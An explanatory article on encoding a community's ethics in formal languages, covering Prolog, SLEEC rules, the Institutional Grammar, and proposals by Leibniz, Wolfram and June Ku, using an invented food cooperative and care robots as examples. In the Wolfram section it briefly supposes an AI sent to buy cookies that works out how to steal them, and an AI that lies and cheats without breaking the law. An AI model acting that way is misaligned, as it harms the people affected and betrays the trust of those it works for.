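# Writing a community's ethics in a programming language: how it is done and where it fails

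## What does it mean to formalise an ethical worldview?

Formalising an ethical worldview means expressing a person's or group's beliefs about right conduct in a language precise enough for a computer to process. The result is an encoding, which a program can search for contradictions, use to derive what someone ought to do in a given case, or use to steer a machine. The idea developed in machine ethics, the field concerned with giving machines moral behaviour, and in the computational study of law, where researchers translate regulations and contracts into logic. So far, they have built only small encodings of ethics, such as a set of rules for a care robot or for a drone that looks for diseased trees. No community is known to have adopted a formal language for its ethics as a whole.

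### The parts of a worldview

Koltko-Rivera's 2004 definition describes a worldview as covering "both ... what is and what ought to be" (quoted in Integral Leadership Review's *A Summary of "The Psychology of Worldviews"*). An encoding that contains only rules is therefore incomplete, because a worldview also includes facts.

An invented neighbourhood food cooperative illustrates these parts. Its members believe that nobody should go hungry, that those who worked have first claim on food, that the cooperative must keep its promises of food, and that nobody may disclose a member's hardship. One food parcel is left. Asha is hungry but did not work. Ben is not hungry, but he worked and the cooperative promised him the parcel.

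The four beliefs are of different kinds. The duty to keep promises and the ban on disclosure are norms, statements that some conduct is required, permitted or forbidden. The prior claim of those who worked is a priority, but an incomplete one, since it puts workers ahead of non-workers without putting work ahead of hunger. "Nobody should go hungry" may be a norm, which a decision either meets or breaks, or a value, something good that a decision can serve to varying degrees.

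Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, express this difference computationally by treating norms as conditions to satisfy and values as objectives to pursue within the limits the norms set. Whether feeding the hungry is a norm or a value changes the outcome for Asha and Ben, though the cooperative's members may never have asked themselves which they meant. If it is a norm, like keeping promises, the cooperative breaks one of the two norms whoever takes the parcel home, and the conflict stays unresolved. If it is only a value, the promise rules out every option except giving the parcel to Ben, and Asha's hunger has no effect unless someone adds a rule for overriding promises.

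Values and norms rest on concepts and factual beliefs. The members need some shared idea of what counts as work, including whether looking after a sick parent does, and of how hungry someone must be to count as hungry. If they believe that another delivery will arrive in the morning, they might well ask Ben to wait, even though their values and norms haven't changed.

### Languages, knowledge bases and inference

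A formal language has exact rules for what counts as a sentence and an exact meaning for each sentence. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, give a small specimen in Prolog, a programming language based on logic:

```
woman(jane).
childof(teddy, jane).
motherof(X,Y) :- woman(X), childof(Y,X).
```

The first two lines state the facts that Jane is a woman and that Teddy is her child. The third is a rule that X is the mother of Y if X is a woman and Y is X's child. A line with a missing bracket is no longer a sentence of Prolog, whereas a reader of English would hardly notice the slip. Together the three lines form a knowledge base, a stored collection of statements that a program called the inference engine can reason with. When asked for every mother and child, Prolog returns Jane and Teddy, although nobody typed in that Jane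 is Teddy's mother.

The specimen also has an ontology, the list of concepts an encoding may use, with their definitions and relations. This list is very short, with no concept of a father and no way to distinguish a birth child from an adopted one. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, compare such choices to "a strong pair of glasses", which sharpen some things and blur others. In one of their examples, whoever builds a program for medical diagnosis has to decide whether alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome are diseases, which doctors dispute. Likewise, someone who builds an ontology that recognises only completed shifts as work has taken a side on the sick parent before anyone writes a rule.

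Two groups may also use different terms for the same thing, or the same term for different things. *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* proposes shared ontologies as a remedy, but notes that some differences in vocabulary reflect real differences in purpose. Agreeing on terms would not remove those differences in purpose.

The choice of engine also matters, because Prolog treats as false whatever it cannot prove. In Troquard and colleagues' program for a care robot, the programmer represents an undressed user by leaving out the line stating that the user is dressed. In the cooperative, where members keep hardship private, the same convention would count a hungry member who has told nobody as not hungry.

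### One norm in four forms

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) lists 100 restricted versions of English that fall between everyday English and logic. A norm for a care robot, worked out by Townsend and colleagues (2022), shows what changes as a rule moves from one to the other. In everyday English, a care worker might say that the robot should open the curtains when someone asks, but protect their dignity if they aren't dressed, and not insist on that if it is making them frantic.

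The next step is prose in a fixed pattern, with the same few keywords in the same order each time:

> IF the user asks for open curtains THEN the robot opens them, UNLESS the user is undressed IN WHICH CASE the robot keeps them closed and explains why, UNLESS the user is highly distressed IN WHICH CASE the robot opens them.

Fixed patterns can also describe people's rules. The Institutional Grammar, which the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom devised in 1995, breaks any group's rules into who must, may or must not do what, under which conditions, and the consequence of breaking the rule (the "or else"). *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) describes software for labelling these parts in a sentence, whether the rule comes from a statute or an unwritten custom. In one example, an officer who observes or learns of a violation must fine the violator and report them to an authority. The coder labels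 "officer" as the actor, "must" as the force of the rule, "fine and report" as the action, and observing or learning of the violation as the condition. When a rule is stated without a condition, the default in the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) is that it holds "under all conditions". The cooperative's ban on disclosing hardship would then apply even when a doctor needs to know, which the members may or may not intend.

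A third form is a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. SLEEC (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) is one for norms of this sort. On the model of the rules in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), the curtain norm, without the spoken explanation, might read:

```
when AskedToOpenCurtains then OpenCurtains within 1 minutes
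unless userUndressed then not OpenCurtains within 1 minutes
unless userHighlyDistressed then OpenCurtains within 1 minutes
```

The formal rule still looks like English, but the writer must first declare every term as either an event, whose name is capitalised, or a measure, which is information the robot can read at any moment. The language also lets a rule include a deadline. The care worker never mentioned one, so somebody has to invent one or leave it out.

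Last comes the logical formula. Troquard and colleagues arrive at the following, apart from a double negation that they keep on purpose:

> (a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The signs ∧, ¬ and → stand for "and", "not" and "if ... then". The letter *a* means that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed, *h* that the user is highly distressed, *o* that the robot ought to open the curtains, *n* that it ought not to, and *s* that it ought to explain. Nothing in the formula is vague, but it leaves out dignity, which was the care worker's reason for the exception, so nobody could use it to work out what the robot should do in another case, such as an open door.

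To translate the rules, Troquard and colleagues had to decide what "unless" means. They follow the philosopher Quine and take it to mean only "if not". On this reading, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot to open them for an undressed user, just as "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves it possible that Ana joins remotely from Rome. The words after IN WHICH CASE have to state what the robot should do when the user is undressed. The choice is defensible, but logicians made it, and care workers, lawyers and patients might each have understood the sentence differently. A smaller gap is that propositional logic treats *o* and *n* as two unrelated letters, so a set of rules that produced both would not count as contradictory until someone added a line to exclude that combination. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission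 and prohibition, exists partly to supply such links.

A precise text can still be easy to read. Kuhn gives the highest mark for precision to a tiny language whose sentences all have forms like "Every A is a B", which anyone can read. However, that language can express very little. English is at the opposite extreme, since it can express anything but is rarely precise.

### What people want an encoding for

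How far a group needs to formalise its ethics depends on its purpose. If it only wants to state a view clearly enough to argue about it, a fixed pattern is often enough. *Governance in Practice* (2026) uses a light version of the Institutional Grammar to compare how open-source software projects write down their members' powers and duties. The cooperative could do this on paper, and would probably discover that "prior claim" doesn't specify what the claim is prior to.

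Computing what follows from an ethical view requires a formal language. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which eight specialists, from fields including law, medicine, philosophy and engineering, wrote 233 SLEEC rules. A checking tool helped them find 40 faults. It checks for faults such as rules that clash in some situation and sets of rules that still permit an outcome the writers wanted to prevent. In one clash, a smoke alarm requires the robot to contact the emergency services, but another rule blocks the call because a person lying on the floor has not consented to it. People reading rules one at a time can easily miss such a case, probably just because there are so many combinations. The participants also lost time to typing errors and undeclared terms, often guessing at the cause, so the team built a better editor. The study lists no patients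 or residents among those who wrote the rules.

An encoding can also direct a machine. In Troquard and colleagues' design, the robot hears the request, senses that the user is dressed, derives the obligation to open the curtains and passes it to the software that plans its movements. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds a label for scope, so that some rules apply in a hospital and others in a restaurant, or only by day. This use is the most demanding, because the machine must be able to detect every condition, including "highly distressed", and the rules must yield an action. The cooperative's members can discuss the clash between Ben's promise and Asha's hunger for as long as they like without settling it, but a program that controls the parcel has to settle it, because keeping the parcel is also a decision.

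### Validity and faithfulness

Suppose a volunteer writes a rule that hungry members come before everyone else, adds that Asha is hungry and Ben is not, and asks the computer who gets the parcel. The computer returns Asha, and the reasoning is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. For an encoding, this means that a conclusion follows from the encoded statements, which a computer can check. An encoding is faithful when it matches what the people it is meant to represent believe. This one is not faithful, because the volunteer decided that hunger outranks a promise and the members never agreed to that.

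Faithfulness is not the same as truth, either. A group can hold false beliefs, and a faithful encoding would reproduce them.

Brun's *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument* discusses an example from outside ethics. "Every horse is an animal" implies that every head of a horse is a head of an animal. One proposed formula for that conclusion does follow from the premise, but translated back into English it means "every horse with a head is an animal with a head", which is true but is a different statement. Brun treats a formalisation as a formula together with a key to its symbols. One of his tests is that a formalisation must not license inferences that people firmly judge to be invalid, so applying the test requires someone to make that judgement.

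Mathematicians meet the same problem in autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary text into a formal language by a language model. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof of the formal statement, but Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) point out in *The Faithfulness Gap* that the statement may be a different theorem from the one the author intended. On their test set, checking that a translation was well formed caught 41.2% of the altered translations. Their own method, which generates statements that should follow from the original and tests whether they follow from the translation, caught 89.6%, with false alarms on 3.0%. They still define a faithful translation as one that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the original sentence. For the cooperative, the people to ask are its members, but they may disagree with each other, and some may follow a rule for years without endorsing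 it.

*FaithformBench* (2026) identifies a failure called silent correction, in which the original statement is wrong but its translation is true. This failure matters especially for ethics. In the cooperative's case, a translator might notice that the members' beliefs about hunger and promises conflict, add a ranking without telling them, and return a consistent set of rules. The rules would pass every check for contradictions, but they would attribute to the members an opinion about Asha and Ben that none of them had expressed.

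## Who has proposed a language for this, and what is it for?

The hope of settling moral questions by calculation goes back at least to the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who trained as a lawyer. According to Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, the young Leibniz saw jurisprudence as logic applied to moral questions, and in 1670 he told Thomas Hobbes of a plan to reduce Roman law to a few general principles. He tried the same approach on politics in a 1669 paper that offered demonstrations for choosing the king of Poland, and in a 1671 paper that urged Louis XIV to conquer Egypt. Leibniz wanted the Egyptian campaign to draw French armies away from Holland, so he presumably chose his conclusion before he worked out the argument for it.

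### Leibniz's calculus

Leibniz's general method owed much to Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher who hoped to convert people to Christianity by combining eighteen basic principles, such as goodness and wisdom, under fixed rules. Gray (2016) writes in *"Let us Calculate!" Leibniz, Llull, and the Computational Imagination* that Leibniz criticised Llull's categories but kept the underlying ideas that complex concepts break down into simple ones, which form an "alphabet of human thought", and that people can calculate with these. Two people who disagreed could then say, "Let us calculate, without further ado, to see who is right."

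This required more than signs that stood for ideas. In 1668 the English bishop John Wilkins had published a language with symbols for more than 10,000 concepts. In present-day terms, it was an ontology without an inference engine. Leibniz admired it, but Couturat reports that Leibniz thought his own plan was as far above it as algebra is above the symbols of chemistry, because algebra lets people reason by manipulating the signs themselves.

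Leibniz also brought "ought" into the calculus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he defined an act as obligatory if it is necessary for a virtuous person, permitted if it is possible for one, and forbidden if it is impossible. The laws that connect necessity and possibility then carry over to ethics, so if keeping a promise is obligatory, breaking it is forbidden. The definitions leave open how a virtuous person behaves, and Leibniz answered that such a person obeys all laws, harms nobody and is benevolent to everyone. That would hardly help the food cooperative decide whether a virtuous storekeeper gives the last parcel to Asha, who is hungry, or to Ben, who was promised it.

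Leibniz never finished the language. In a 1714 letter quoted by Gray, he still hoped to create it if he had fewer distractions or some talented young helpers. He promised that with it, all errors "except those of fact" would be mistakes in calculation. For ethics this is a large exception, since many moral disagreements depend on facts, such as whether another delivery will arrive in the morning.

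### Wolfram's symbolic discourse language

The best-known modern version comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist turned software developer whose company makes Mathematica and the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha. In *Dropping In on Gottfried Leibniz* (2013), he noted that Leibniz imagined applications in law, medicine and theology as well as science. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (October 2016), he argued that it was time to build what Leibniz wanted. Few people had tried since Leibniz. Wolfram names Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down everyday knowledge for computers, as a rare large project, and suspects that the work fell between linguistics, computer science and philosophy.

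Wolfram proposes a symbolic discourse language, starting from the problem of writing contracts. Lawyers write them in stylised English to be as precise as they can, but some vagueness always remains because the meaning of English words depends on how people use them. Programming languages are exact, but they mostly represent variables and functions. A symbolic discourse language would be exact and would also represent the things people make agreements about. Wolfram's own product, the Wolfram Language, partly does this. In 2016 it had a detailed entry for a banana, but it could not express "you should eat a banana", because it had no useful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat".

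To add "eat", a designer picks one standard meaning, for example the ingestion of food by a person or animal, and ignores the rest, including the programmer's sense in which a function "eats" its arguments. Wolfram's company had done the same with "plus", which in its language only means addition. "You" becomes a placeholder for a particular person. Wolfram doesn't define "should", although it matters more than "eat" for encoding ethics. The essay treats the terms of a contract as imperatives, statements that make something happen, whereas an obligation can go unmet and still be binding.

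Even a word as simple as "eat" is hard to define. If the cooperative promises that every member will eat today, someone has to decide whether being fed through a tube counts. Wolfram accepts that such decisions need human judgement and doesn't expect a general theory to supply them. The designer adds concepts one at a time and tidies up later.

Wolfram acknowledges that the language would remove the nuance and "poetry" from what people say, along with many differences between cultures. Wolfram|Alpha converts "2+2" and a friendly request for the same sum to the same form, so both get the answer 4. The aim is to capture "some meaning that one can then compute with", whether or not it is the true one. If tone matters, a designer could add a separate track for emotion. Losing nuance seems acceptable in a contract but is less so in a community's ethics, where members may want to preserve the overtones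 of a word like "dignity".

Wolfram also wants people to write in the formal language from the start, so that the code is the original and any English version is only a guide. The parties to a contract can agree to this, and then there is no earlier text that the code has to match. But a community's moral beliefs exist before anyone encodes them, so even if its members adopted code as their official ethics, they would still have to ask whether it matched what they believe.

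Some of the facts a program needs call for judgement. Wolfram's example is a contract about fruit of "Fancy Grade". An expert can recognise the grade from photographs, and a neural network can learn to do the same from examples, so the contract could tie payment to the network's grading. The parties could then read the whole contract but not see how the network grades the fruit. A care robot's rule about a "highly distressed" user would have the same problem.

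### Several constitutions that can fork

Wolfram discusses ethics in the essay because AIs need a code of conduct. An AI sent to the shop for cookies, for example, may work out how to steal them. Wolfram thinks law alone won't be enough, because an AI can lie and cheat without breaking it. A sufficiently complete discourse language could express ethics as well as law, though philosophers and religious writers have codified ethics far less than lawyers have codified law.

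Wolfram dismisses two ways of choosing the ethical content as hopeless: combining all the world's ethical systems and having AIs learn ethics by watching people. Letting AIs adapt to local custom might be useful but would not be a complete solution. A single principle such as maximising happiness doesn't settle much either, since someone would have to decide whether to maximise the average, the median or some other feature of how happiness is spread across people. A formal language can express each of these choices, but no calculation shows which is right.

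Wolfram concludes from this that there should be several AI constitutions, just as there are several countries. They need not follow national borders, since AIs have no fixed location. One might serve people of a certain temperament, and groups could copy a constitution and change the copy, as programmers do when they "fork" a software project. Wolfram doesn't know how this would work but finds it more plausible than one constitution for everybody.

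Forking would suit groups that can live apart, but it does less for people who share something. If the cooperative split into one group that puts hunger first and another that puts promises first, each would have a consistent constitution, but there would still be only one parcel between them. A constitution also has to change over time, and Wolfram sees no way to do this without fixing something in advance. For example, a clause that replaced 1% of the code every year would need a rule for choosing the 1%.

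### Does irreducibility count against code?

Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility limits any such constitution. A process is irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by running it. For example, rule 30 is a tiny program that colours rows of cells black or white, with each cell depending only on three cells in the row above. Its pattern is so complicated that there is probably no shortcut to the later rows. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, Wolfram holds that such behaviour is everywhere, in nature as well as in software, so any set of laws for AI will have unintended consequences.

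Wolfram argues by analogy with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Mathematicians wanted axioms that would describe only the ordinary whole numbers. As Wolfram presents the result, no finite set of axioms can do this, because stranger number systems will always satisfy them too. Likewise, no finite set of principles would permit only the conduct people want.

The analogy is loose, because a mathematician may want axioms that describe exactly one structure. Few communities want norms that settle every question of conduct, and norms can rule out particular acts while leaving most conduct open.

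The argument from irreducibility has a similar gap, because a given program can be predictable even if there is no general shortcut for predicting programs. The care robot's curtain norm depends on only three yes-or-no conditions, so a person could check all eight combinations. Wolfram accepts something close to this for contracts, where he expects many of the questions people naturally ask to need only modest computation. But the eight combinations don't include a photographer in the street, or a user who learns to feign distress to get the curtains open. Checking the rules alone won't reveal such surprises, because they come from conditions the rules don't include.

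To the extent that Wolfram's argument works, it applies to any finite set of instructions, including those written in prose. His evidence is the history of human law, which legislators wrote in ordinary language and had to keep extending as new situations arose. Training an AI on examples does not avoid the problem, since Wolfram thinks the behaviour of neural networks is probably irreducible too. The argument rules out a complete list of principles, but it gives no reason to prefer prose to code. It also does not establish how often the surprises will come or how bad they will be.

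A person applying a rule written in prose may notice an absurd result and stop, whereas a program will carry on. But a programmer can test an encoding on thousands of invented cases before anyone relies on it. Code therefore looks most attractive where people can test it beforehand and someone can still overrule it afterwards.

### Principles to choose from

In a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Joe Walker, which *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* reproduces in part, Wolfram again denied that any list of principles could be enough. He added another reason, that ethics can't be divided into separate problems as science often can. To decide whether to kill three giraffes or eighteen llamas, for example, one would have to consider the beliefs of the people who live with giraffes, the trade in llama wool and much else.

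Wolfram still asked for a "formalisation of ethics". It would list perhaps two hundred principles, such as that an AI must always have an owner, and people could choose which ones to adopt. The need had come up in Wolfram's own work. ChatGPT could now write Wolfram Language code, but Wolfram hesitated to let it run whatever it wrote on a personal computer. Banning it from changing any file would also have prevented much of its useful work.

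One commenter complained that Wolfram was recommending the kind of framework he had just condemned. The two positions are compatible if the menu is meant only to let people state their choices, without promising that those choices cover everything. Wolfram seems to mean this, and imagines protesters a few years later carrying placards against principle 34. The point about separability is harder to reconcile with a menu. If principles affect one another, choosing number 23 without number 24 may change what 23 requires. A cooperative that chose both "keep promises" and "feed the hungry" would still have no answer for Asha and Ben.

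Another commenter thought Wolfram was too pessimistic and offered a small test. Speaking loudly is fine, including on a Monday. It is wrong in a public library, unless the library has invited the speaker and there is no microphone. Most people find these judgements easy, which suggests that ethics can be broken into parts to some degree and that rules with exceptions can capture some of it, though it doesn't show that the exceptions ever end.

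### Extending a charter automatically

In one alternative design, the ideological inference engine, people write a starting set of statements in ordinary language rather than a formal one. The set could be a charter, one side of a debate or a record of their thoughts, and the statements may contradict each other. A language model then proposes further, similar statements. In one version, a second model keeps only those that the existing statements seem to support. Another component scores an AI's behaviour by how well it fits the growing collection, and this score replaces human ratings in the AI's training. The designer borrowed this structure from expert systems, the rule-based programs of earlier AI, but replaced much of their logic with language models.

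The engine is also designed to look for weak spots. It sets aside some of the statements and tests whether the rest would still stop the AI from violating the ones set aside. If they wouldn't, it generates more statements on that subject.

The design works only if a small seed contains enough information to grow into the right ideology. The designer compares the problem to sharpening a blurred photograph, where many sharp pictures fit the same blur. A model could propose, based on the cooperative's beliefs, that a promise lapses when keeping it would leave someone hungry, or that it doesn't, and it could find support for either. Either addition could misrepresent what the members believe. Even validity is a matter of judgement, because "follows from" here means only that a language model accepts the inference. The design is a proposal, with several options for each part and no working system.

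### Computing values from brains

In MetaEthical.AI, June Ku encodes a theory of metaethics instead of a list of values, and leaves the program to work out the ethics. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Ku's reason, given in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, is that human values are complex and a list with one dimension missing could lead to very bad results.

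The program's input is a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. For each brain, it searches for a decision algorithm, which describes the person in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm should match the brain's causal workings, summarise the person's behaviour compactly and interpret the person charitably. The program then computes how the person would respond to every possible input. It combines the values of the many people this person could become, giving more weight to those who better meet the person's own standards for making decisions. A further step finds a compromise between different people.

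In Ku's theory, the simplest mental states refer only to sensations, and a mind comes to refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes its sensations. Ku points out in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* that if we instead matched a brain's states to the things that usually cause them, similar brains in different surroundings would seem to have different values. An observer who met only early humans might conclude that they valued nutritious food or healthy babies.

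Ku wrote the code in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. The code assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody can run it as intended. It also uses the length of the shortest program that would produce given data. This length is impossible to compute in general, and Ku would replace it with an approximation. Ku estimated that about 42% of the code's procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. The code is best read as a philosophical theory in an unusually exact notation, which is partly how Ku presents it.

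A question recorded in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* exposed a fault in the program's compromise between people. The result depended on how the program divided up the possible outcomes. A simple points system, not Ku's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose five members of the cooperative rank giving the parcel to Asha first, giving it to Ben second and leaving it in the store last, while two rank Ben first, the store second and Asha last. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, Asha beats Ben by 10 to 9. Now suppose the encoder splits the store into "top shelf" and "bottom shelf", a difference no member cares about. A first choice is now worth three points and a second choice two, so Ben wins by 16 to 15. Ku accepted the objection and planned to rank lotteries over outcomes instead, which can also show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

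MetaEthical.AI still depends on its author's decisions, but at a different point in the process. Ku had to decide what counts as a charitable interpretation, which possible selves deserve more weight and how to balance one person against another. The result would also describe what people would value under certain ideal conditions, which may differ from what they believe now. Even if it worked perfectly, it could therefore be an unfaithful encoding of their present worldview, and the members would have no rules of their own to check it against.

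### The claimed benefits, and later proposals

Supporters of these languages hope for four main benefits. One is that people can inspect the rules that govern a machine. This works for rules that people write, less well where a neural network supplies the facts, and hardly at all for values that a program computes from brains. Another is that disagreement becomes explicit, as when one group adopts principle 24 and another refuses it. This may be the most secure of the four benefits, because it needs neither a complete list of principles nor a machine that obeys them.

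A third benefit is that software could work out the consequences of a rule. Wolfram imagines software that warns a lawyer what a new clause would imply, or tests a contract on many cases for bias. The checking tool for SLEEC rules already does something like this on a small scale. The last benefit is that each group could edit its own copy to suit itself. Wolfram's forking constitutions would allow this, but in 2023 he was still describing the menu of principles as something to develop.

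Later work has mostly addressed narrower problems. *ME*, a 2025 paper on modelling ethical values, concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by earning numerical rewards. Programmers commonly set those numbers by hand, and the paper proposes mathematical models of values as a better basis. The Formal Ethics Seed Ontology builds on an existing ontology of more than 20,000 concepts, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms. Wolfram prefers many constitutions, but a 2026 proposal would give AI constitutions a small core of values that civilisations share. It would derive the rules of behaviour from those values, as theorems are derived from axioms.

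In all of these, researchers or individual enthusiasts do the writing. A project at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona comes somewhat closer to a community encoding its own ethics. Researchers there are working with doctors to model beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, so that software can show the doctors how well their decisions fit these values. The doctors are a community with a stake in the result, but the researchers devised the mathematical framework, and the four values come from a 1979 bioethics textbook.

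## How is a worldview written as code?

Published methods for writing a worldview as code share most of their steps, though there is no standard procedure. The writer chooses the concepts, states the facts, writes the norms, adds exceptions and sets priorities. People can then ask the program a question and read its explanation. The order is looser in practice, because writers often notice a missing concept only when the program gives an odd answer.

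### Concepts and facts

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a principle into a concept that a robot can use. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The rule writers start from a broad principle, here autonomy, and pick a concrete proxy for it, here assent. They then connect assent to something the robot can detect, such as a spoken yes or no, which gives them a term, `humanAssents`, to use in rules. Sometimes the robot has to change instead. For instance, under a duty of care, a robot that can detect that someone is unwell also needs a way to call for help. If the rule writers cannot make the rules and the robot's abilities fit together, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot, and they count that as a good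 outcome.

A proxy is much narrower than its principle, and someone who reads only the finished rule may not know what it was for. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) record the principle alongside the proxy. In their design for body sensors that monitor a patient's health, the entry for consent names the principle (autonomy), the proxy (consent) and the sources (medical ethics and the regulations on health care and data protection). Software then turns the entries into SLEEC rules. A similar record would have linked the care robot's curtain rule to dignity, but only as a label for people to read, because the program does not reason with it.

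In the food cooperative, three concepts are enough to describe the quarrel over the last parcel. In Prolog, the facts and the three norms in dispute might read:

```
hungry(asha).
worked(ben).
promised(ben).

violates(give(X), hunger)  :- hungry(Y), Y \= X.
violates(give(X), promise) :- promised(Y), Y \= X.
violates(give(X), claim)   :- worked(Y), \+ worked(X).
```

The sign `\=` means "is not the same person as", and `\+` means "Prolog cannot prove that". The last line means that giving X the parcel violates the workers' prior claim if somebody worked and Prolog cannot prove that X did. If we ask what giving the parcel to Asha would violate, Prolog returns `promise` and `claim`. For Ben, it returns `hunger`.

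The line about hunger also contains an unstated belief about causes, that a hungry person who does not get this parcel will stay hungry. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) write such beliefs separately from values and call them mechanisms. In their program for a house's lights, one mechanism is that people can see if it is day or if the lights are on. Anyone who finds a mistake in a mechanism can correct it without changing the values.

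### Norms and exceptions

The curtain rule had two exceptions. A rule with three, from *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, gives a better view of how a program handles them. It is for a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises at a rehabilitation centre. When the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The exceptions come in a fixed order:

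- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, it asks on a screen what they would like to do.
- If they have physical problems from the exercise, it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Troquard and colleagues translate such rules by placing each exception inside the one before it, so that a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply. The exercise rule then becomes four simple conditionals, where a comma means "and":

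```
resting, not short                    -> next exercise after 1 minute
resting, short, not encouraged        -> encourage
resting, short, encouraged, not hurt  -> ask on the screen
resting, short, encouraged, hurt      -> suspend session, alert nurse
```

Exactly one line fits any resting patient, so the rule's lines cannot conflict. But if a patient completes every repetition and hurts a knee on the last one, "short" is false, so the robot shows the next exercise. A patient who hurts a knee halfway through gets encouragement first. The designers chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse whenever someone lost motivation, and they leave severe injuries to other parts of its software.

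Calinescu and colleagues read the word "unless" differently. In their version of SLEEC, the last exception whose condition is true wins, whether or not the earlier ones apply, so both patients would get a nurse. Either reading is workable, and a writer who knows which one the program uses can word a rule to get either behaviour. The danger is that the text of the rule doesn't show which reading the program uses. The curtain rule doesn't reveal the difference either, because it gives the same result under both readings.

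The designers of the exercise robot tested its software on 750 simulated cases with random conditions, and it picked the obligations they expected every time. So the software follows the rules as its designers read them, but the test didn't measure whether the rules are good. Four academics who had published on SLEEC reviewed the rules, but no patients did. Even these four disagreed about a rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, but the designers sided with another, who thought it merely reflected the law.

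An exception can also remove too much. The home robot of Calinescu and colleagues had a rule to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never have called for the people who needed help most. A checking tool found the fault by comparing the rules with the robot's purpose. The repair restricts the exception to responsive people, so the robot needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets a response.

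The same rule causes the smoke-alarm clash that Kolyakov and colleagues describe. Calinescu and colleagues remove the clash by shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one, but the robot then has to respect a conscious person's refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would probably have been closer to what people mean by respecting a refusal. The checker can't show which repair is better, since both remove the contradiction.

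Some exceptions depend on what the people affected have agreed to. In another example by Troquard and colleagues, customers at a post office take numbers. Ana has number 3 and has agreed to give way to blind customers. Luc has number 5, is blind and has asked for priority. When number 3 comes up, the program calls Luc and thanks Ana. If Luc had not asked, it would have called Ana. The cooperative could use the same approach. If Ben says he doesn't mind waiting, giving the parcel to Asha no longer breaks a promise, and the program can give it to her without ranking hunger against anything.

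### Priorities in Formal Raising

If Ben does mind, the cooperative has to decide which norm takes priority. It could write an exception for every pair of norms that might clash, but the number of pairs grows quickly as it adds norms. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) rank the norms instead of using exceptions. The title refers to raising an AI system as one would a child, so that it learns values along with its abilities. Drechsler and Plump propose feeding their program's verdicts back into an AI's training. So far they have built the part that reaches the verdicts, a small program in C.

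The program needs a list of possible actions and a list of ethical properties. Each property has three parts:

- a violation test, which returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 if it does not
- a priority, such as 100 for protecting life or 50 for truthfulness
- a mark that says whether the property is strict.

To compare two actions, the program first looks at the strict properties. If one action violates a strict property and the other violates none, the program rejects the violator, whatever else is at stake. Otherwise it counts violations at each priority level. For an action *a* and a level Π, the count is

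> V_Π(*a*) = the sum of *v*ᵢ(*a*) over all properties *i* with priority Π

where *v*ᵢ is the violation test for property *i*. The program starts at the highest level and works down until it finds a level where the two counts differ. The action with fewer violations there wins, and nothing at the lower levels matters. If the counts are equal at every level, the program reports that the case is undecided. A person can then decide, or add a property that separates the two actions. Drechsler and Plump do not want a hidden tie-breaker, which would give "a false impression of ethical certainty".

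In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, which is a violation at level 100. Giving a false location violates truthfulness, which is at level 50. The program compares the number of violations at the higher level first, and only the truthful answer has one there, so it ranks the lie as better. The exception follows from the ranking of the levels, so nobody had to write "lying is allowed when it protects life" as a separate rule.

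The numbers only set an order, so a priority of 100 is not twice as important as one of 50. The tests also don't count how many people are affected, so an action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a hundred each violate "protection of life" once. If the action that endangers only one person requires a lie, the two actions tie at level 100, and the program chooses the honest one, which endangers a hundred people. A writer could prevent this by adding a separate property for each person's life, but then the verdict would depend on how many properties there are.

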